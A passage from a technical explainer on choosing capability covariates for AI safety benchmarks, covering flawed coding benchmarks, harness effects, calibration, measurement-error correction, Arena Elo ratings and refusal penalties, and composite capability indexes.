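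The search for faults covered 138 problems that an earlier model, OpenAI o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found material faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set, not counting any among the problems that o3 solved. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure differences in real ability. Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", after an earlier estimate of 5–10% errors.

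OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which is more than the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound, so they must have been passing some broken ones. They can do this because some of the automated tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Faulty tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so a reader can't correct for them by adding a fixed amount to the score.

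### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and a model has to remember what it learned on earlier turns. A harness is the software that presents a test to a model and passes its answers back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also carries over the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Under the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. Under the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with reasoning off (35.2%) than at low effort.

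An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar jump. It scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once the developers turned on the same two features, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Mixing harnesses exaggerates progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol took the first score from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness.

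If ARC-AGI-3 were the covariate and the slope 0.6, Astra's expected safety score would be 22 points higher with one harness than with the other. Using one harness for every model avoids the worst errors, but the choice of harness still matters because models may not gain equally from better memory. ARC Prize now reports both results because one compares models under identical conditions and the other shows how well each model performs with the features its developer built for it. The sensible choice for adjusting a safety score is the harness most like the one in the safety test. If an agent-safety test discards the model's reasoning after every step, a capability score from a harness that keeps that reasoning overstates what the model could do in the test.

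Some differences in set-up barely affect scores. Developers have run SWE-bench Verified on different subsets, with 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks and calculates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But when Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and re-ran key models, their scores rose significantly. Its default graph now shows only results from the new version. For prompts, *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends giving every model the same set of prompt configurations and comparing models within each one.

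### When one test is the right covariate

These objections assume that the covariate must stand for general capability. For narrower questions, a single test with the same content and format as the safety test can be the best choice.

Calibration is the clearest case. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets about 70% of answers right when it is 70% confident. Two common measures are the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better for both. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score into two parts:

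Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's confidence, p is the share of answers that are right at that confidence, and E is the average over all answers. The first part is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second part shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero, so the difference between their Brier scores, 0.09 and 0.24, comes entirely from accuracy.

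Real models show the same difference. Ren and colleagues measured the Brier score and RMS calibration error on MMLU questions, reversed both so that higher meant better, and correlated them with accuracy on those questions. For chat models, the correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for RMS calibration error. The figures for image classifiers on ImageNet were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. Comparing models by Brier score therefore mostly means comparing their accuracy.

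MMLU accuracy works well as the covariate here, even though it is an imperfect measure of general capability, because the adjustment is meant to test whether the calibration score adds anything to accuracy on these particular questions. The two scores share the same subjects and answer format, and a leaked question affects both. A broad capability score would include mathematics and reading skills that have little to do with confidence about exam answers.

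The same reasoning applies to tests that alter existing questions. AdvGLUE adds typos, rewording and other changes to tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, to test whether models still perform well. Its capabilities correlation is 65.5%, but Ren and colleagues found 61.7% for the GLUE tasks from which AdvGLUE and a companion test were built, so most of the correlation was already present in the unaltered tasks. Adjusting for accuracy on the unaltered questions would show how well a model handles the changes. Effective robustness in image recognition makes this kind of adjustment, with accuracy on the standard photographs as the covariate.

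A result from matched material applies only to that material, and a model that is well calibrated on exam questions may be overconfident when it writes code. A deeper objection to matching comes from research on how well people judge their own performance. Psychologists often equalise performance on the underlying task, or adjust for it, and *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that this can add bias as easily as remove it. Language models have a similar problem, because post-training can change both accuracy and calibration. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. A base model and a chat model with equal accuracy still differ in their training, so a gap in calibration between them may be an effect of post-training.

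### Correcting for known error

If the reliability r is known, errors-in-variables regression corrects the slope by dividing it by r. In the earlier example, 0.42 / 0.7 recovers the true slope of 0.6. The same correction works for the two safety tests. Adjusting for the MMLU-like test subtracted 0.443, the square of 0.8 × 0.832, from their correlation of 0.64. Dividing 0.443 by the reliability of 0.692 gives 0.64, and subtracting this instead removes the false agreement.

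Correcting with the wrong reliability r can distort the result as much as not correcting. If a researcher assumes a reliability of 0.8 in this example, the partial correlation is still 0.19. If they assume 0.6, it becomes −0.38, and two tests that have nothing in common beyond capability appear to conflict.

The correction also does less for individual models than for the slope. With the repaired slope the residual is

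residual = constant + u − be

Errors-in-variables regression removes capability from the residuals, but the capability test's measurement error now counts in full instead of only r times as much. A model that scores five points too high on the capability test by chance loses 3 points of adjusted safety instead of 2.1. The method is therefore more useful for checking whether a safety test tracks capability than for ranking models by their residuals.

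Regression calibration corrects the covariate instead, by pulling each uncertain score towards an average. If every score has the same reliability and moves towards the same average, this only rescales the covariate, and the residuals don't change. It helps when some models' scores are more uncertain than others, as in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost for a given level of capability, where the error in the capability estimates varies widely. Under the usual formula, a model keeps a fraction τ² / (τ² + s²) of its distance from the average, where τ is the standard deviation of true capability around that average and s is the model's standard error. With τ = 10, a model with a standard error of 5 keeps 80% of its distance, and one with a standard error of 10 keeps half. The study's main version pulls scores towards the average of models first priced in the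 same month. For safety scores, this would bring release date into the covariate, along with whatever safety training was usual at the time.

Both methods assume that the error is random and unrelated to safety, and leaks that favour one developer violate that assumption. Dividing by the reliability is exact only when the relation is linear. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes this limit when it uses the division as an approximation in a nonlinear model. A test's relation to capability is also nonlinear near the test's ceiling, so the division is only approximate there.

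Somebody also has to estimate r. With two measurements of the same thing, X₁ and X₂, the usual estimate is

r ≈ 1 − var(X₁ − X₂) / (2 × var(X₁))

The idea is that the true value cancels in the difference, leaving only error. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) applies this to scores that two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, gave to occupations, and estimates a reliability of 0.88. It then uses each model's scores as an instrument for the other's, which keeps only the variation the two share. This raised the estimated effect on wages by 25%, from 0.080 to 0.100. The paper presents the increase as confirmation, but a reliability of 0.88 implies an increase of only 14%, to 0.091.

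The estimate requires the two errors to be independent. If a researcher split MMLU in half and treated the halves as X₁ and X₂, both halves would share some errors, such as those from the answer format or the harness, and the estimate would count these as capability. Because MMLU has thousands of questions, the halves would agree almost perfectly and r would come out close to 1, far above the 0.69 in the example.

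Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat capability as an unobserved (latent) variable and use scores from several tests to estimate both capability and the error in each test. This approach favors composite scores. It also assumes that the errors of different tests are unrelated once capability is accounted for. Kearns adds that structural equation models of language model capability ignore model size, which affects nearly every score, so the latent variable can be little more than a proxy for parameter count.

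Such a statistical model also needs a lot of data, and the safetywashing analysis had only 26 chat models. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated how many observations the model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 when the covariate is a strong confounder. It needed about 80 with a perfectly measured covariate, 180 with a reliability of 0.8, and 1,200 with a reliability of 0.4.

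A safety researcher who has only one capability test and doesn't know its reliability can follow Westfall and Yarkoni's suggestion to repeat the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities and check where the conclusion changes. They tried this on two personality questionnaires that both measure agreeableness. Each seemed to predict drug use independently of the other, but that conclusion held only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, and they were estimated at 0.73 and 0.79. Similarly, if a safety result holds only when MMLU is assumed to be almost perfectly reliable, it is weak evidence of anything beyond capability. Where the data cannot support a correction, *Measured or Real?* advises researchers to report that they declined to make one.

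## Human-preference ratings such as Arena Elo

Arena is a website where anyone can send a request to two anonymous AI models, read both answers and vote for the better one. Voters see the models' names only after voting. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A model's rating depends only on how often voters prefer its answers and which models it is compared with, not on any check of whether the answers are correct.

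### From votes to a rating

Counting each model's share of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength β and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the calculation as a logistic regression. Each battle is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying these by 400 / ln 10, about 174, and adding a constant puts them on the scale that chess players use:

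P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their battles, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. With a 10-point lead, the expected win rate is 51.4%. A tie usually counts as half a win for each model. The name "Arena Elo" comes from the chess rating system, which uses the same curve but updates ratings after each game.

Only the gaps between Elo ratings matter. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted win rates, so a rating of 1,300 means little without the other models' ratings from the same day.

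### The case for the rating

Arena users write their own prompts, including requests for letters, code and advice that have no answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which introduced the platform, presents this stream of new prompts as the platform's main advantage over fixed tests. If a safety test consists of open-ended conversation, the Arena rating may cover the relevant abilities better than an exam such as MMLU does.

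Closed models can also have Arena ratings, including frontier models whose developers keep training compute secret. Arena accepts any model that the public can download, reach through an API or use in an app, and requires at least 1,000 votes before listing it, according to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

Human-preference ratings also have no answer key to leak and no maximum score. A stronger model can keep winning, at least while voters can tell which answer is better. If two proofs both look right to a voter, the voter may choose the more readable one even if only the other is correct.

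Developers can still train for the kind of prompt that Arena users send. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a gain in human votes, but the experiment does show that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style prompts.

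### Style and length

Voters also reward presentation. To separate it from content, Li and colleagues added style features to the regression, a method they call style control. The chance of a win then depends on the difference in strength plus a weighted sum of differences in style. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The other features count headers, bold text and lists, and had much smaller effects than length. When style was held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

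The style-controlled rating is probably the better capability covariate, though it can remove some real differences in capability along with style. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more likely to be right, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate the two. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) adds controls for emoji counts and emotional tone, with the same warning about hidden causes. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also controls for loading time.

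### Changing prompts and retired models

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number describes a model's strength against every opponent, but the rating also depends on what people ask. In August and September 2025, a popular image generator drew users who asked for pictures in text-only battles. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the filters that the site added to remove these prompts. A filter can catch an obvious mismatch, but a gradual shift in prompts from trivia to programming would change the ratings without anyone making a mistake.

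Retiring models makes ratings from different periods harder to compare. Two models that were never matched against each other can be compared only through common opponents. If Arena retired a model before users turned to programming, its rating still reflects the earlier questions. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had retired 205 of 243 models without notice, while its official list of retired models had 47. They argued that such removals can break the assumptions behind the ratings. Open models were especially likely to be retired. This is a good reason for a safety comparison that spans several years to use models that were active at the same time.

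By 2026, researchers could also choose among several Arena ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists separate leaderboards for text, web development, images and agents, and in October 2026 the site began counting image votes from agent sessions towards the image ranking. An agent-safety study that adjusts for the text rating is adjusting for performance on a different kind of task from the one it studies.

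### Private variants

The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* mostly concerned private testing. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, and Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. A developer who publishes only the best-scoring variant benefits from luck as well as quality. (Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which had submitted models of its own.)

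The inflation from luck is easy to estimate. If a model wins, loses and ties a third of its 1,000 battles each, its rating has a standard error of about 9 points. Among 27 identical variants, the best score will on average be two standard errors too high, or 18 points. If Arena then collects 2,000 fresh votes on the released model and pools them with the old ones, about 6 points of that inflation remain. Arena estimated an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading as fresh votes arrive. The same arithmetic gives 12 if each variant had 3,000 votes. So Arena seems right that luck alone cannot produce the gains of over 100 points that it says a simulation in the paper shows.

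Fresh votes don't remove the other part of the gain, which comes from finding the variant that voters actually prefer. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators calling this kind of optimisation "a positive thing". It may be good for users, but it is a problem for a capability covariate if the winning variant is friendlier but no more capable. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version separately.

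Arena's policy in 2026 addresses part of the critique. When a model gets a score before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Scores from anonymous testing are preliminary until the model receives "enough" fresh votes; Arena had earlier promised a threshold of 2,000. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and reweights battles so that unequal sampling does not bias the ratings. But it still lets each developer test several private variants, with no fixed limit, and does not publish the scores of withdrawn variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap, perhaps three at a time, and for every score to be public.

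The operator, LMArena, also sells evaluation services to the model developers it ranks, a business it began in September 2025. This isn't evidence of bias, but it makes public data and code more valuable. LMArena releases its ranking code and a fraction of the votes.

### Refusals cost votes

Arena ratings fail the requirement that safety training not affect the covariate, because voters dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to find refusals in 49,938 single-prompt Arena battles. Models refused on ethical grounds in 2.66% of answers. These refusals won 8% of their battles, and only 4% when the other model answered normally. Normal answers won 36% of theirs (many battles end in ties). With the models, answer length and similarity to the prompt held constant, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points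 and raised the chance of losing by 32.

Two models that are equally capable and write equally well can get different Elo ratings if one refuses some requests that the other answers. When both answer, they split the votes evenly. When the more cautious model refuses, Pasch's estimates imply that its average result falls by about 0.35, from 0.50 to 0.15, counting a tie as half a win. If it refuses an extra share f of all requests, its average result is 0.50 − 0.35f, which the Elo formula converts into a rating gap.

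| Extra refusals | Average result | Rating lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.493 | 5 points |
| 5% | 0.483 | 12 points |
| 10% | 0.465 | 24 points |
| 20% | 0.430 | 49 points |

Suppose that safety scores normally rise by 0.1 points for each rating point. With 10% extra refusals, the cautious twin's expected safety score is 2.4 points lower, so the adjustment adds 2.4 points to its score, on top of any change the refusals made to its raw score. On a safety test where better-rated models do worse, the adjustment would lower the twin's score instead.

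A model can get this bonus even when its refusals prevent no harm. In Pasch's data, an automatic moderation filter had not flagged 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and many were harmless, such as light jokes or questions about cheating in video games. A model that refuses more of these prompts could score no better on a safety test and still look safer for its rating. Refusals did somewhat better on flagged prompts, with a win rate of 11%, compared with 7% on the rest.

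How far to trust the table depends on whether refusals cause the lost votes. Both models in a battle get the same prompt, which rules out many other explanations, but refusing models may differ from the others in ways that Pasch didn't measure. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to isolating the effect of refusal. He used conversation logs in which the same model, given nearly identical prompts, sometimes refused and sometimes answered, largely by chance. In 7 of the 13 cases that he could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. Refusals therefore seem to put users off, but the size of the effect varies with the model and its users, so a single correction for all models would be wrong for some of them.

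Models also lose votes when they admit ignorance. Pasch found that refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current data, won 16% of the time. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which users were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (made-up answers). A model that declines to guess could therefore lose rating points for the behaviour that honesty tests reward.

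Newer models may lose less from refusing if they refuse less bluntly. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, and in Pasch's data longer ethical refusals did better. The votes he analyzed all predate 2025, so the table may overstate the loss for a model that explains its refusals and offers an alternative.

Refusals also affect comparisons between proprietary and open models. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled users' choices in Arena data and found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often. This let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. A rating that includes those prompts will therefore understate the gap in answer quality.

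A fairly simple repair is to control for refusals in the style-control regression, for which Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible extra feature. With a feature for which side refused, the fitted strengths would compare models as if neither had refused, although any refusals the classifier missed would still count against the model. Another option is to use ratings from prompts that almost never lead to refusals, such as ordinary programming requests, but this narrows the abilities covered.

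### Outcome or control

Ren and colleagues classed Arena as an alignment benchmark rather than as a measure of capability, reasoning that developers often define alignment as giving people answers they prefer. Arena ratings had a correlation of 62.1% with their twelve-test capability score and 61.5% with training compute. For comparison, the average correlation among the capability tests was 67.5%. They concluded that a developer can raise a model's Arena rating by making the model more capable and then present the increase as progress in safety.

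Other papers, such as PropensityBench, use the same rating as the capability measure. PropensityBench found a weak relation between the rating and unsafe behaviour, and refusals could be part of the reason. If cautious models behave more safely but lose votes for refusing, their lower ratings can hide a tendency for capable models to be safer.

When Arena Elo is used as an outcome, it needs adjusting for capability, and the residual still doesn't measure safety. The residual reflects whatever voters like beyond ability, including tone, formatting and a willingness to answer. A developer could raise the residual by removing refusals of harmful requests. Showing that alignment work made a model safer requires a test in which refusing such requests raises the score.

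Controlling for the Arena rating removes only part of capability. The rating's 62.1% is almost the same as the figure for MATH, which removed very little of the false agreement between safety tests in the earlier illustration. The comparison slightly favors MATH because it was one of the twelve tests in the score, while Arena was not. Some of the shortfall may also reflect real conversational skill that those tests don't measure.

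The ordinary rating is still a good covariate for a company choosing between two chatbots that users like equally well. In that case, the rating should include votes lost to refusals, because they are part of what the company would give up.

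## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

A score built from many benchmarks can be more reliable than any one of them. One test may have leaked and another may penalise a model's answer format, but errors like these partly cancel in an average if they are unrelated. If k tests each have reliability r, their average has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging twelve tests as good as the MMLU-like one in the earlier illustration (r = 0.69) would give a score with a reliability of 0.96. Averaging does not cancel errors that the tests share, such as those from a common answer format.

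A plain average weights every benchmark equally and works best when every model has a score on every benchmark. Other methods derive the weights from the data or estimate each model's ability when models have scores on different benchmarks.

### The first principal component by hand

Ren and colleagues built their capability score from twelve benchmarks: LogiQA, PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande, COPA, MedQA, ARC Challenge, MMLU, MATH, LAMBADA, GSM8K and BBH. Four of these (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA) test everyday common sense, and two (MATH and GSM8K) test mathematics. None tests the use of software tools, which agent-safety tests require.

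The calculation starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark, 26 by 12 for the chat models. Standardizing each column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, stops benchmarks with widely spread scores from dominating. The calculation then finds the twelve weights that make the weighted sum of standardized scores vary most across models, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. These weights are the first eigenvector of the benchmarks' correlation matrix. A model's weighted sum is its score on the first principal component (PC1), which is the projection of its standardized scores onto that eigenvector.

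The calculation can be done by hand for two benchmarks and four invented models. The exam test has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the mathematics test has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Model | Exam | Maths | Exam, standardized | Maths, standardized | PC1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 46 | 20 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.70 |
| Beech | 58 | 20 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.85 |
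| Hazel | 62 | 60 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.85 |
| Oak | 74 | 60 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +1.70 |

The correlation between the tests is the average product of the standardized scores, (1.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.4) / 4 = 0.8. With weights v and w, the variance of the weighted sum is

v² + w² + 2 × 0.8 × vw = 1 + 1.6vw

because v² + w² = 1. This is largest when the weights are equal, at 1/√2 or about 0.707 each. Hazel's score is then 0.707 × 0.2 + 0.707 × 1.0 = 0.85. The variance of the PC1 scores is 1.8, out of a total of 2 for the two tests together.

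Two positively correlated tests always get equal weights. With three or more, the tests that correlate most strongly with the others get larger weights. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same method to a newer set of tests. The weights it lists range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

A model's PC1 score depends on which other models are in the analysis. Among the chat models whose scores Ren and colleagues report, the range is from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and zero is the average of all 26 models in the analysis. Adding ten frontier models would change the means, standard deviations and weights, and so every model's score. To score a new model without changing the other scores, a researcher can save the original means, standard deviations and weights and apply them to the new model.

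Standardizing can also exaggerate small differences between models. If every model scores between 88% and 92% on one test, standardizing gives those scores the same spread as scores from 10% to 90% on another test, even though most of the variation within those four points may be luck.

### Principal components and factors

A principal component summarizes everything that varies in the scores, including each test's errors. Factor analysis rests on a stronger assumption, that one unobserved ability F lies behind all the tests and that whatever else affects a score is specific to that test:

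z = λF + e

Here z is a standardized test score, λ is the test's loading (its correlation with F), and e is everything specific to the test, including error. F accounts for λ² of the test's variance, and e accounts for the remaining 1 − λ². If the e's of different tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so we can work out the loadings from the correlations. The usual estimate of F then weights each test in proportion to λ / (1 − λ²).

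Take three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The third could be a noisy test or one that mostly measures something else.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Correlation with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
| Share of weight in PC1 | 39% | 38% | 23% | 0.90 |
| Share of weight in the factor score | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.93 |

PC1 gives almost a quarter of the weight to Test 3, the poor test, and measures F no better than Test 1 alone does. The factor score gives Test 3 almost no weight. Squaring each score's correlation with F gives a reliability of about 0.80 for PC1 and 0.86 for the factor score. Adjusting for PC1 would therefore leave about 20% of the effect of capability in the residual, compared with about 14% for the factor score.

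The two scores differ most when there are few tests and some have much weaker loadings than others. If all the loadings are equal, the two methods give the same ranking and the same relative spacing. A dozen fairly similar tests come close to this. In the safetywashing composite, MATH is the test most likely to lose weight under factor analysis, because it correlates comparatively weakly with the composite.

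Factor analysis is the better choice in principle, but two tests with nearly the same questions violate its assumption of unrelated errors.

### Ten mathematics tests and one of everything else

Suppose a set of fourteen benchmarks has ten in mathematics and one each in knowledge, programming, reading and planning. The mathematics tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, and every other pair of tests correlates at 0.4. A plain average gives mathematics 71% of the weight because ten of the fourteen tests are in mathematics. The first principal component (PC1) gives it 81%, because PC1 is the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most, and the largest group of related tests dominates it. A single-factor model does even worse, at about 95%, because it treats what the ten mathematics tests share as general ability and most of the variation in the other four as error.

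Averaging the ten mathematics tests into one before the analysis reduces mathematics to 21% of the weight in PC1. This can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A is one standard deviation above average on every mathematics test and average on the other four tests, while model B does the reverse. On the fourteen-test PC1, A scores 0.98 standard deviations and B scores 0.23. On the five-test version, A scores 0.32 and B scores 1.08. If safety scores rise by five points for each standard deviation of capability, averaging the mathematics tests moves A's expected safety score from 3.8 points above B's to 3.8 points below it.

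Neither set of weights is correct for every purpose. A safety test made of mathematical problems might justify weighting mathematics heavily. But the researcher has to avoid letting the number of available tests determine the weights, since mathematics tests are common partly because they are easy to mark.

Real collections have milder versions of the problem. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at least seven of them in mathematics. Four of those seven are versions or tiers of FrontierMath, though ECI counts only the newer version when a model has taken both. Overlap also affects indexes that don't use principal components, such as ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which set out ECI's method, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight.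 The paper suggests fitting the method to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, but many benchmarks don't publish results for each question.

### Abilities, difficulties and overlapping tests

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, with a score for every model on every benchmark. Comparisons over several years never have one, because nobody runs FrontierMath on models from 2020 and few developers still report Winogrande for new models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table.

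They fitted a model based on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

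| Expected result | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability gain needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

A steep benchmark separates models well when their abilities are near its difficulty, but hardly at all when they are all far above or all far below it. On ARC-AGI, for example, one more point of ability adds about five percentage points to the expected score near ability 145, but only about a tenth of a percentage point at 170.

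Models that were run on both old and new tests make it possible to compare older and newer models that have no test in common. Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 1. Model P was run only on the old test and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model Q scored 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one. The log-odds of these scores are about +2 and −2, so Q's ability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's. Model R was run only on the new test and scored 50%, so its ability equals the new test's difficulty, which is 4 units above P's ability.

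This is a reason to keep saturated benchmarks in an index. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the organisation added older tests, with scores from developers' own reports, because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. However, the link depends on Q's scores being accurate. If leaked questions had raised Q's result on the old test from 88% to 95%, R would appear almost 5 units above P.

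The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of Winogrande at 0 and its slope at 1, and the current ECI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of scale does not change the residuals, because it only rescales the covariate uniformly.

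Uneven stretching affects the residuals, and *The Price of Intelligence* gives a real example. The study links model generations through ten anchor benchmarks. It could check nine of them, and six behaved differently for models of equal ability released in different years, which is what leaked questions would produce. Refitting the abilities without those six barely changed the ranking of 496 models (rank correlation 0.998). But it changed the spacing between models enough to roughly halve the estimated relation between capability and price, from 1.00 to 0.48 in log price per standard deviation of capability. A safety regression also uses the distances between models, so two capability indexes that rank models almost identically can produce quite different residuals. The capabilities correlation would hardly change, because it uses ranks.

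Spacing is also doubtful at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them.

### How precise an ability estimate is

An ability estimated from forty scores is more certain than one estimated from four. *The Price of Intelligence* gives standard errors for 782 models, ranging from 0.033 to 3.337 with a median of 0.135. It estimates the variance of true ability across all the models at 0.825. The regression calibration formula from the discussion of single benchmarks then gives a reliability of 0.98 for an estimate with the median standard error and 0.07 for the least certain estimate. If safety scores rose by ten points per unit of ability, the standard error of the expected safety score would be about 1.4 points in the median case and 33 points in the least certain.

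Zhu found that ability estimates were more certain for the most capable models than for the least capable, despite expecting the opposite because the best models score near the top of many tests. The median standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, because developers and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. An analysis that includes many small or old models should therefore give their residuals less weight, or at least report the uncertainty next to them.

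Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which define the scale. Each interval contains the model's true position relative to those two with 90% probability, if the statistical model is right. Someone computing residuals from ECI can draw many plausible sets of abilities from the fitted statistical model, rerun the safety regression on each, and see how much a given residual changes. Drawing each ability separately from its published interval is easier, but it ignores that errors in estimated benchmark difficulty shift many models' abilities together.

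The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether one number is enough to describe a model's capability. *The Price of Intelligence* checked its ability estimates against question-by-question results on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but on chess puzzles it was only 0.10. Even a precise estimate of general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well a model solves chess puzzles, and the same would be true for a safety test that depends on an equally unusual skill. Epoch AI likewise notes that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

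### Other choices that move the score

If base and chat models were combined in one table, which Ren and colleagues avoided, PC1 would partly reflect the effect of post-training on the twelve tests. A chat-only score avoids this problem and fits most safety tests, which examine chat models. However, it can't show how much capability a model gained or lost in post-training. To measure that change, one could score the base and chat versions with the same saved means and weights.

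Researchers must also decide how to handle missing scores. Ruan and colleagues had gaps in less than 1% of their table, so the method of filling them hardly mattered. For the principal components in its *Claudiness* article, Epoch AI kept only models with at least eight scores and filled each gap using the five most similar models. This makes an unusual model look more ordinary than it is, because its missing scores are estimated from those of its neighbours. A latent capability index can be fitted without filling the gaps, but this requires assuming that the missing results would have followed the same curve as the rest. That assumption fails when developers publish only their best results. Epoch AI counters this with its own test runs and with independent leaderboards, which report poor results as well as good ones.

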